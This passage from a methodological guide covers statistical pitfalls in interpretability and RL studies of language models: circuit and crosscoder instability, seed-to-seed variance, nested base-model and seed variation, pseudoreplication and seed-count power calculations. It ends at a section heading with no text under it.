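Circuits also depend heavily on the prompts and on the settings of the analysis. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. They bootstrapped the prompts, drawing repeatedly from the original set and allowing repeats, to imitate new samples. They measured how similar the circuits were with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

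The average index under bootstrapping was 0.56, which is what two circuits of 20 edges each would score if they shared about 14 edges. Newly generated prompts gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Bootstrapping is supposed to imitate new samples, yet new prompts produced more agreement than resampled ones, so 0.56 may exaggerate the instability. Changing the analysis settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some combinations of settings produced circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit was only 0.07 to 0.09.

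Part of this instability comes from the importance scores of single edges. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the scores exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The study of activation intensity by Zhang, Hao and colleagues used a similar approximation but averaged over all edges, which should reduce independent errors. A claim that RL strengthened one edge would need much more repetition.

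Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. At that threshold, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 18. A study comparing arms could use a less stable circuit if the effect were large, but it would have to report the variation.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

The crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) takes one activation per token from each of two models and scores every feature on both activations. It averages the two scores for each feature and keeps only the highest averages, about 200 per token in the paper's experiments. It then rebuilds each model's activation by combining these values with that model's own feature vectors.

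A feature's relative norm for model A is

‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

where d_A and d_B are its vectors in the two models and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A value of 0.5 means that the feature contributes equally to both models, and a value close to 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to A. Crosscoders rarely produce features that belong to only one model, because a feature that helps to rebuild both reduces the training error more. In a comparison of a Llama and a Qwen model, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, which means that the Llama vector was about eight times as long as the Qwen one.

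*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that a penalty commonly used to train crosscoders can make a concept seem new in the fine-tuned model when the base model has it too. The paper proposes latent scaling, a check that measures more accurately how strongly each feature is present in each model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated-feature crosscoder, a variant that reserves some features for each model and prevents the other model from using them. On artificial data with known concepts, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives. They consider that a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many, but it is less suitable for a study of causes. The experimenter decides in advance how many features to reserve, so that number doesn't measure how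 much training changed the model.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Training a separate crosscoder for each run would give every run its own list of features. Du and colleagues avoid this with Fixed-SAE Track, the method behind the drift scores described earlier. It uses one pooled dictionary for every checkpoint. A study with several arms could also use one dictionary, trained on equal amounts of activations from every arm, including the controls. If the amounts differ, the dictionary will tend to fit some arms better than others.

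During the main GRPO run, the set of active features changed gradually, and by the end its Jaccard overlap with the base model's set was 0.72. About ten features accounted for much of the drift. The team also checked whether the dictionary still fit the model, and found that the share of variation it failed to explain rose only from 52% to 54%. This small rise is reassuring about the comparison over time, but the drift scores would not show any change confined to the unexplained half.

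Du and colleagues repeated the training with different algorithms and datasets but did not report repeating any one recipe with new seeds. The drift scores from four algorithms had an average rank correlation of 0.42. A feature for arithmetic operators drifted by 0.47 under GRPO on hard problems, 0.81 under GRPO on a broader mixture and 0.16 under REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm. (All three are far above the maximum of 0.060 in the paper's comparison of layers, probably because that comparison used separately trained dictionaries, and drifts from different dictionaries may not share a scale.) The direction of the change seems fairly robust. The differences in size could come from the algorithm, the data or the seed, and these runs can't separate their effects.

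The team also tested other kinds of dictionary. Among the sparse types, best-match similarity for the directions that RL strengthened most averaged only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. With every type, however, features for formatting became stronger and features for problem content became weaker, so this general finding is more secure than any claim about one numbered feature.

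### Reproducible features with no detectable role in the task

A feature that is specific to the RL model and reappears with every new seed may still have nothing to do with how the model performs its task. Fujisawa and Kondo (2026), in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, tested this on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained crosscoders on activation pairs from the base model and a version trained on mathematics with GRPO and LoRA, then selected the features most specific to one of the two models. These features passed a test for reproducibility across seeds.

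They then ablated the features (removed their contribution while the model ran). As a control, they made random ablations of matched magnitude, because any sufficiently large disturbance can make a model worse. In 100 paired ablations, removing the selected features had no detectably greater effect on the task than the control. The test could have missed a small effect. For example, if the two ablations led to different outcomes on 20 of the 100 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, and the test would usually miss a true difference of 5 points.

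Fujisawa and Kondo also compared the base model with itself. They trained 12 crosscoders with identical activations on both sides, and none produced a feature specific to one side. When the two sides received activations from separate halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the comparison of the base and RL models. These features were about as stable across seeds as those from the base-RL comparison.

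That test used only one model, so the features it found could not reflect a difference between models. They arose because each side had to rebuild activations that the other side didn't have, and they recurred because every seed faced the same mismatch. A procedure can respond consistently to an artefact, so finding the same features across seeds does not show that the models differ.

This kind of mismatch can easily occur in a study of RL. If each model is run on its own answers, the activations being compared come from different text, and the crosscoder may find features specific to the text. Both models should therefore be run on the same text, token by token. Fujisawa and Kondo found far fewer model-specific features when they paired the base and RL models properly, and they interpret the remaining ones as consistent with a general drift in the activations.

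Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive result in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They report that a small set of RL-specific features causally mediates tool calling (writing structured requests to outside software) in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, since a tool call depends on a strict format that a few features could plausibly control, whereas solving a mathematics problem involves many steps. The two teams also used different models and crosscoders.

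The tool-calling study also shows how much the choice of dictionary matters. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders with various settings on the same pair of models. When they replaced the RL model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, correct tool calls rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%. The rise had a standard deviation of 9.7 points across the crosscoders, so a team with only one crosscoder could easily have reported a rise of 20 points or of 40.

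Ablating a feature only in the trained model can't show that training made it more important. Chen and colleagues disrupted features that were specific to the fine-tuned model's list of strongest pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the average effect on the output was 12 times that of random features matched for how often they fired, so these features mattered. But their effect relative to that of features specific to the base model's list was smaller in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. One would expect the opposite if fine-tuning had built a new mechanism from them. The team therefore claims that the structure changed but doesn't claim that the mechanism did.

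### Random controls also vary

The result of a random ablation depends on which components are selected. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied attention heads, the units within an attention block that each move information in their own way. Each test sequence contained a pair of random tokens and later repeated the first, so the correct next token was the second. Pythia 1B predicted it 4.05% of the time. As a control, Xu removed randomly chosen heads, matching the number of heads the suspected circuit had in each layer.

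In the original results, removing one random selection of heads raised accuracy to 36.05%. Xu then tried eight more random selections, which averaged 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points and a range of 0.65% to 28.30%. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that removing random heads improves this ability ninefold. Xu looked for a consistent mechanism behind the large rise but found none. In OLMo 1B, the standard deviation was only 0.40 points, and the original control was typical.

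Xu recommends at least five selections when the control has a large or surprising effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. Repeating the control every time is safer, because a single selection in Pythia could have landed close to the baseline and hidden the variation. Repeats also take little compute, because they need no further training. If the chosen set were no different from 19 random sets, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20.

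The random sets also have to resemble the chosen set. Du and colleagues identified features that seemed to support arithmetic. Removing them from the RL model reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the features matter for arithmetic, but the team had selected features that were strongly active during mathematics, and a random set may contain many that are barely active. A control matched for the size of the disturbance, like Fujisawa and Kondo's, would rule out the possibility that accuracy fell simply because the model lost more of its activation.

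### Checks to pass before comparing arms

In a **base-against-base null**, the team runs its whole procedure, including the step that selects interesting features, with the base model on both sides. For a crosscoder, both sides should read the same text, as they will in the real comparison. This null is easy to pass because the inputs from both sides are identical, so a failure points to a serious fault in the procedure. Comparing two runs that differ only in their seeds is a stricter test, since it shows how many "specific" features appear without any difference in recipe. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, requires the real crosscoder to find at least twice as many specific features as a null one. The factor of two is a convention, but fixing it in advance prevents a team from adjusting it to suit the result.

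The main analysis also needs to include the base model. Chen and colleagues found that 1% of the active features in their Qwen base model received 42.7% of the total connection weight. The GRPO model had the same concentration, which anyone who examined only that model could have attributed to RL.

The team reports the repeat-measurement error, which is how much the difference between arms changes with new prompts, a new dictionary and a new analysis seed. If the measurement variance is a fifth of the variance between runs, it increases the standard deviation of the results by only about 10%, and more repeats would add little. If the two variances are equal, the increase is about 40%, and averaging over several dictionaries is probably worthwhile.

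To test whether the feature affects the model's answers, the team ablates it in both the base and the trained model and compares the effects with those of many random ablations of equal magnitude. If the team chose the feature from thousands of candidates, it should use new prompts for this test and correct for the number of candidates it tried. A feature that fails the test can still serve as a marker of training. The team could show that the reward changed the feature, but not that this change improved the model's answers.

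## Estimating how much runs vary and why

Two runs of the same recipe produce different models, so two arms will differ somewhat even if the factor under study has no effect. The noise floor is the spread of results among runs that differ only in their seeds. A team has to know the noise floor to interpret a difference between arms.

Henderson and colleagues showed how misleading this spread can be in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the groups, although they differed only in their seeds. Of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, about six should look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. A team that trains five runs with each of two recipes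 sees only one such comparison.

### Seed variation in current language models

Recent studies of RL in language models mostly report small variation in accuracy. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using five seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using tools, with three seeds from each of two starting checkpoints. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write programs, and *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models mainly on mathematics, both with three seeds per arm. In the table below, only the Greek-language study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL for its repeated runs.

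| Study | Training | Seeds | Average score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SD-Search* | RL | 5 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| *PRIOR*, one starting checkpoint | RL | 3 | 69.6 | 0.2 |
| *PRIOR*, other starting checkpoint | RL | 3 | 67.5 | 1.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | RL | 3 | 61.6 | 0.2 |
| *QLPO*, 7 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO | RL | 3 | 68.7 | 0.5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised | 3 | 73.8 | 4.4 |

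Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a Qwen model three times with the same recipe, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data. In the test, each model always chose its most probable next token, so the differences came from training and not from sampling. The three runs averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% across mathematics, common-sense and logic questions. Most of the second run's shortfall was in logic, where it scored 35.6% and the others scored 56.2% and 54.0%. It also left out the requested answer line most often. Because the other two runs almost agree, this looks more like an occasional bad run than an even scatter, and a standard deviation describes that pattern poorly.

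Every difference in accuracy that the team had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point range among these three runs, so the team withdrew five conclusions it had already written down.

The extra noise could come from the recipe's learning rate, which was 2e-4 compared with 1e-7 in *QLPO*, and from LoRA, which adds matrices that start from random values. Supervised training is probably not the reason. According to *SD-Search*, supervised fine-tuning generally varies less between seeds than RL does, although the paper's own figures for the two are almost equal, at 0.7 and 0.8 points. Teams tend to repeat a recipe only after they have tuned it to train reliably, so the low figures in the table may understate the noise in a new setup.

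Standard deviations from so few runs are rough estimates. With three runs, a 95% interval for the true value extends from about half to six times the estimate, if the results follow a bell curve. For the Greek study, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out. For an estimate of 0.5 points, it is 0.3 to 3.1. So no single small figure in the table proves that its setup has little noise, although it's reassuring that several studies agree.

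Pooling the arms of a study gives a better estimate. The hypothetical study of the formatting bonus had four arms of three runs. Averaging the four variances gives a standard deviation of 2, with an interval of about 1.4 to 3.8. This assumes the arms are equally noisy, which may not be true. In *PRIOR*, the standard deviation in one arm was more than five times that in the other. With three runs per arm, equally noisy arms would produce a ratio that large about 6% of the time. The arms may therefore have differed in noise, but six runs are too few to be sure.

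### The noise depends on the measure

A team needs to estimate the noise floor separately for each measure, even when the measures come from the same runs. In the GRPO runs that *QLPO* used as a baseline, accuracy varied by 0.5 points around 68.7% (less than 1% of the average), while average answer length varied by 1,076 tokens around 9,256 (about 12%). A smaller model showed the same pattern, with lengths varying by 245 tokens around 2,095.

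Zheng and colleagues found a similar contrast in their 32-billion-parameter models. The overall share of problems solved had a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less, but the share of hard problems on which the model's program gave a wrong answer or crashed had a standard deviation of 3.3 points in one arm. The effect of the reward was still clear, since 37.5% of programs failed in this way when the reward counted only small test cases and 49.0% did when it counted all test cases.

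The largest contrast comes from supervised training of a speech-recognition model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained six models with the same recipe but different seeds. The models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. The model that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the others.

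The likely explanation is that training makes runs similar only in what it rewards. Models that earn the same reward may differ in anything the reward ignores. A reward for correct answers does little to constrain answer length or most internal features. An internal measure may therefore vary across runs more like answer length than like accuracy.

Researchers also have to compare noise with the effect they are studying. Kirouane and Petrocheilos considered the length of the reasoning text stable because it was 132, 148 and 152 words in their three runs. The spread was about 7% of the average, slightly more than the 6% for accuracy. Length was still the safer measure, because fine-tuning had cut it by more than 800 words, while the effects on accuracy were only a few points.

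Very little of this evidence concerns internal measures. One exception is *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), which used RL to train a small network with memory to find a ball in a grid of rooms. It then tested how well a linear formula could read the number of elapsed steps from the network's internal state. Across 20 seeds, the formula explained 84% of the variation on average, compared with 52% before training, and the figure rose in 19 of the 20 runs. The direction of this internal change is therefore highly repeatable. But the paper doesn't report the spread across seeds, and the network had about 11,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

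In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) gave 276 small language models the same supervised fine-tuning and measured how much each model's weights changed in total. The amount differed between models, and those that generalised better tended to change less (a correlation of −0.40). The base models came from different pretraining seeds, so the result doesn't show how much the change would vary between fine-tuning seeds. A team studying a feature or direction under RL will usually have to estimate the noise floor from its own runs.

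### How RL can magnify small differences

In RL, the model writes the answers it is trained on, so a small difference between two runs changes the data each run uses next. Supervised runs use the same answers, at most in a different order.

Suppose a model solves a hard question 10% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers. There is a 43% chance that all eight are wrong, in which case the question produces no update. For about half of all pairs of seeds, one run gets an update from this question and the other doesn't. The run that got the update is then more likely to find a correct answer next time. If its success rate rises to 15%, its chance of finding at least one in eight samples is 73%, compared with 57% for the other run.

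Other parts of the process reduce the differences between runs. A run trains on thousands of questions, so good luck on one tends to offset bad luck on another. A run that falls behind on a question can also catch up later, because the runs ahead of it stop getting updates from that question once they always answer it correctly. Runs can thus reach almost the same accuracy by different routes, with different habits and features. This effect disappears when the reward carries no information, which may be why the random-reward runs without clipping in *Spurious Rewards* improved or got worse depending on the seed.

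### The sources of variation

Finished models vary for several reasons, and the most fundamental is the pretraining run. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed for the starting weights and data order. The models' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned all the models on a new geometry task and tested them on combinations of cities that never appeared together in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

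To separate variation due to pretraining from variation due to fine-tuning, Yang and Park picked 43 of these models at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. The pretraining run accounted for 73.6% of the variance in the results. It accounted for 89.9% in a smaller grid of seven models with 14 seeds each, but that figure is inflated because the team had chosen those seven to include very good and very bad models.

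Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explained why a starting model was good. When Yang and Park recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten models, a model's original score predicted almost nothing about how well its weights or data order would do in a new combination. The effect of the fine-tuning seed also depended on the model. Accuracy varied across seeds by 3 to 5 points in the two worst models of the smaller grid, but by 17 to 21 points in three models on the edge of generalising. These models were small and learned an artificial task, so the exact figures may not carry over to RL on large models.

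The post-training seed is the next source of variation. It can fix the order of the data, the sampled answers, any new weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Ginjala and colleagues started every run from identical weights, which ruled out new weights as a source. When they retrained four seeds without dropout, 78% of the original standard deviation remained on their main measure. The order of the data probably caused much of this remaining variation, but they hadn't forced their GPUs to do arithmetic in a fixed order, so they couldn't rule out the hardware.

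Hardware nondeterminism means that the same program with the same seed can produce slightly different numbers. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In RL, a tiny change in a probability can lead the model to choose a different token, which changes the rest of the answer and the resulting update. This doesn't happen on every machine. Reveron-Fonseca repeated six runs on a laptop CPU and got bit-identical weights. On GPUs, a team can estimate the variation from hardware by running one seed several times. If those repeats differ as much as runs with new seeds do, using the same seeds in both arms will not make the arms more comparable.

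Measurement error, which comes from the prompts, the dictionary and the analysis seed, is the last layer.

### Base models and the seeds nested within them

Each post-training run starts from one base model, so the seeds are nested within base models. Write y_ij for the result of the run with seed j on base model i:

y_ij = μ + B_i + P_ij

Here μ is the average over all base models and seeds, B_i is base model i's difference from that average, and P_ij is the further difference due to the seed. The variance components σ²_B and σ²_P are the variances of B_i and P_ij. If the team doesn't measure hardware and measurement error separately, σ²_P includes them.

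The average over n_B base models with n_P seeds on each has a standard error of

√(σ²_B/n_B + σ²_P/(n_B·n_P))

All the runs from one base model share the same B_i, so adding seeds shrinks only the second term. Adding base models shrinks both.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide measured values for this formula in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used three base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, with a different pretraining seed for each of the three. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They then measured how often each model refused harmful requests. The standard deviation of the refusal rate was 2.7 points between base models trained on the same data and 2.1 points between post-training seeds.

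With one base model and four seeds, the formula gives √(2.7² + 2.1²/4), or about 2.9. With two base models and one seed each, it gives √(2.7²/2 + 2.1²/2), or about 2.4. Chang and colleagues calculated the values below from unrounded components.

| Base models | Seeds on each | Post-training runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
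| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.69 |

Two runs, one on each of two base models, therefore give a more precise average than four runs on a single base model. Even an unlimited number of seeds on a single base model would leave a standard error of 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two variances runs from −0.6 to 6.9 squared points, so the two could be equal. But using two base models is more precise whenever σ²_B is more than half of σ²_P, even if σ²_B is the smaller of the two.

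The sizes of the components depend on the measure here too. For refusals of harmless requests, the standard deviation was 4.1 points between base models and 1.9 between seeds, so adding base models would help even more. For refusals of harmful requests, comparing datasets using one model per dataset gave the opposite order to the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

The safety training was supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and the seed changed only the order of the examples. In RL, the model also samples new answers during training, so the seed component could be larger, and a team should not reuse the figure of 2.1 for RL.

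Extra base models are also hard to get because pretraining takes so much compute. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for pretraining one seven-billion-parameter model. Zheng and colleagues needed about 600 GPU-hours, on faster hardware, for an RL run at that size. Most teams will therefore add RL seeds instead, but those seeds can't show how another base model would respond.

### Crossed sources of variation

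Prompts and runs are usually crossed, meaning that a team tests every run on the same prompts. Generalizability theory, developed for test scores and ratings, separates the variation in such designs by source. In a school exam, for example, scores vary because some pupils are stronger, some questions are harder, and some pupils find particular questions unusually easy.

Reveron-Fonseca applied the theory to the grid game. The study trained a network with memory and a smaller one without memory, using 30 seeds for each. Every finished network played the same 64 test maps, and then played each map three more times with new random choices of action. The model for the result of seed s on map m in replay r is

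y_smr = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr

The term a_s is the effect of the seed and b_m is the difficulty of the map. The interaction (ab)_sm shows how much a particular run finds a particular map easier or harder than expected, and e_smr is the variation between replays. With n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r replays, the variance of the average on a fixed set of maps is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_seed×map/(n_s·n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s·n_m·n_r)

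For the network without memory, with success scored as 0 or 1, the variance components were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for replay noise. A run that plays each of the 64 maps once averages the last two over the maps, so its score has a variance of 0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64, or about 0.0055. Replay noise makes up 37% of this, so more replays would help somewhat, but reducing most of the rest would require more seeds.

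Map difficulty had a variance component of 0.0911. It cancels when two runs play the same maps, so it doesn't affect a comparison on this fixed set. For an estimate of the network's average success on new maps, the variance must also include σ²_map/n_m, which is 0.0911/64 here, or a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Training more seeds can't reduce this term. In a language-model study, prompts take the place of maps, so a team that wants to generalise to new prompts needs more prompts.

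The way a study summarises its results also affects the noise. Reveron-Fonseca recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive tests. For the network with memory, replay noise accounted for 76% of the variation in this yes-or-no result, compared with 16% of the variation in final success rate. Replaying the same saved networks changed the result for 8 of the 30 runs. A study that counts a feature as "present" or "absent" after RL may have the same problem, because small measurement errors can push a value across the threshold.

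Researchers can also cross seeds with a factor they are testing. Ginjala and colleagues trained their speech model with three seeds at each of three levels of audio compression. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups' error rates, and compression for 8.3%. For the gap between age groups, compression accounted for 90.8% and the seed for 4.9%. Because there was only one run per combination, the data can't show whether the remaining 6.4% in the ethnicity result came from an interaction between seed and compression or from ordinary error.

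### Pseudoreplication

In 1984, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert coined the term "pseudoreplication" for a common mistake in field experiments. Suppose a researcher adds fertiliser to one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each. The samples show precisely how the two ponds differ, but the ponds might have differed even without the fertiliser. The mistake is to treat the samples as 50 treated and 50 untreated ponds when there is only one of each.

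In an RL study, the replicates are the runs, and the prompts, sampled answers and checkpoints are repeated measurements within each run. Suppose a feature's drift varies with a standard deviation of 2 between runs of the same recipe, and 6 between prompts within a run. A team measures the drift in two such runs, using 1,000 prompts for each. If the team treats the prompts as replicates, it will calculate a standard error of only 0.27 for the difference between the runs. But luck in training typically makes two such runs differ by about 2.8. A significance test would therefore declare them different about 85% of the time, and using more prompts would raise that rate.

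Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, which made the usual interval for a single run nine times narrower. The standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, falling from 1.27 to 1.22. For the group of speakers with the highest error rate, the spread across six seeds was 2.7 times as wide as the interval that a single run would have given.

Repeated attempts at a task have the same limitation. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each trained model ten times on each of 25 machine-learning tasks, and reports no retraining between attempts. The 250 attempts per model give a good estimate of how often that model succeeds on those tasks, but not of how often another model trained with the same recipe would succeed.

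Checkpoints from one run together count as a single replicate, even though their weights differ, because each checkpoint inherits the chance effects of all the earlier steps. If a run happened to strengthen a feature at step 100, the checkpoints at steps 200, 300 and 400 will probably all show it. Zheng and colleagues averaged the last four checkpoints of each run, which is a sensible way to smooth out short-term fluctuations but still gives only one result per run.

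These repeated measurements help reduce measurement error. The simplest safe analysis is to average them into one number per run and then compare the runs. In the grid-game study, Reveron-Fonseca stated the rule that "maps are not replicates" and averaged this way for the final comparisons.

### Choosing the error term

The error term is the variance against which a team judges an effect, and it depends on what the claim is meant to cover.

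| Claim | What must vary between replicates | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| These two trained models differ | Prompts and repeated measurements | Measurement error |
| The reward has this effect on this base model | Seeds | Variation between seeds |
| The reward has this average effect on these three base models | Seeds on each of the three | Variation between seeds |
| The reward has this effect on base models in general | Base models | Variation in the effect between base models |

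For the last claim, the relevant variation is in the bonus's effect on the feature, not in the feature's starting level. Suppose a formatting feature is much more active in one base model than in another. If the bonus and control arms start from the same base models, that difference cancels. The remaining variation comes from the interaction between the reward and the base model, which is how much more the bonus strengthens the feature in some base models than in others.

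Suppose the team studying the formatting bonus extends its experiment to three base models. On each model, it trains two pairs of runs, with the bonus used in only one run of each pair and new seeds for every run. The table shows the difference in drift within each pair.

| Base model | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The average effect is 6. The variances between pairs on the same base model are 2, 2 and 8, which average 4. This is the variance that seeds contribute to the difference between two runs. The three base-model averages have a variance of 13, but part of that comes from seeds, because each is an average of only two pairs. Subtracting the seed part, 4/2, leaves 11 as the variance of the effect between base models.

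If the claim covers only these three base models, the standard error is √(4/6), or about 0.8. The 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 8.6, so the team can say that the bonus strengthened the feature in these models on average. If the claim covers base models in general, the standard error is √(11/3 + 4/6), or about 2.1. With only three base models, the interval runs from about −3 to 15, so the team can't rule out an average effect of zero.

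Pairs on the same base model tend to agree, so the six pairs are not independent replicates. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about 2.2 to 9.8, which would seem to support the general claim only because the calculation leaves out that agreement.

The general claim also depends on the base models being representative of the wider group. Three checkpoints from one developer may share data and training methods, so they provide little evidence about other developers' models, even if the calculation treats them as a random sample.

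More seeds would hardly help with the general claim, since even an unlimited number of pairs on these three base models would only lower the standard error from 2.1 to 1.9. With the same number of runs, the team could train one pair on each of six base models and expect a standard error of about 1.6 and an interval of about 4 on either side of the average. But it could then no longer tell how much of the variation came from the base models and how much from the seeds.

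## Deciding how many seeds to run

The number of seeds a study needs depends on how much its runs vary, how small an effect the team wants to detect and how often it is willing to miss one. Teams often run very few. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 18 RL papers from a 2022 conference that used a common set of simulated-robot tasks. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. Each run takes far more compute with large language models, so the pressure to run few seeds is greater.

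The power of a study is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A common target is 80%, which means the study would miss a real effect of that size one time in five.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a team trains n runs in each of two arms, and the measurement has a standard deviation of σ across runs of the same recipe. The difference between the two arms' means then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, the result is significant at the 5% level if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

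If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest effect Δ that the study can reliably detect is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n ≈ 2((z_{α/2} + z_β)σ/Δ)²

Here z_{α/2} is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. At 80% power, the formula simplifies to about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². Halving the effect quadruples the required number of runs.

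Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points with 80% power takes about 16 seeds per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same calculation for their Greek model, using a standard deviation of 4.4 points and 90% power. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. They could not run that many in either case. The only accuracy effect they kept, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, came from comparing 15 separately trained arms.

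Verma concludes that most small gains reported in RL would not hold up under this calculation. But the result depends heavily on σ, and several recent RL studies of language models found standard deviations of a point or less. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the formula gives one run per arm as enough to detect a gain of 2 points, which can't be right because a study with one run per arm cannot estimate σ.

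### Why small studies need more than the formula says

The formula treats σ as known. In practice, the team estimates it from the same few runs, and if the runs within each arm happen to give similar results, an ordinary difference between the arms will look large. The t-test allows for this by raising the threshold. With three runs in each arm, the difference has to exceed 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96, and with five runs, 2.31. The table shows the smallest effect a study can detect with 80% power.

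| Runs per arm | According to the formula | With the t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.29σ | 3.07σ |
| 5 | 1.77σ | 2.02σ |
| 10 | 1.25σ | 1.32σ |

A team that used the formula and trained three runs per arm to detect an effect of 2.29σ would have about 56% power, not 80%. In the hypothetical study of the formatting bonus, σ was about 2, so with three runs per arm, a comparison of two arms can reliably detect only a difference in drift of at least about 6.

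A bigger problem for planning is that the σ in the formula is usually estimated from a small pilot. The second column below gives the 95% confidence interval for the true σ, as a multiple of the pilot's estimate. The third gives a safety factor. Multiplying the estimate by this factor gives a value at least as large as the true σ in 80% of pilots. These figures assume that the results are normally distributed.

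| Seeds in the pilot | 95% interval for the true σ | Safety factor for σ | Effect on the number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate | 2.1 | × 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | 1.6 | × 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 1.3 | × 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 times | 1.2 | × 1.4 |

For the Greek model, putting the two ends of this interval into the formula gives a range of 3 to about 400 seeds per arm to detect the 6.3-point effect. The estimate of 11 is the best single guess, but a pilot of three seeds provides very little information about even the order of magnitude.

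Small pilots also tend to underestimate σ, which leads teams to plan too few runs. A pilot of three runs underestimates σ about 63% of the time, and about 22% of the time its estimate is less than half the true value. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) works through the consequences for a pilot of five. Detecting an effect of 0.9σ with 80% power in a one-sided test takes 17 runs per arm. If the pilot's estimate is 40% too low, which happens in about one pilot in six, the team will plan for only 7 runs per arm, and its real power will be a little under 50%.

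*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), for example, gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.03 and sensibly rests no claim on a smaller difference. But its allowance for training noise comes from two control seeds. With two seeds, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.45 times to about 32 times the estimate, so 0.03 is only a rough guide.

### How small a p-value can a few runs produce?

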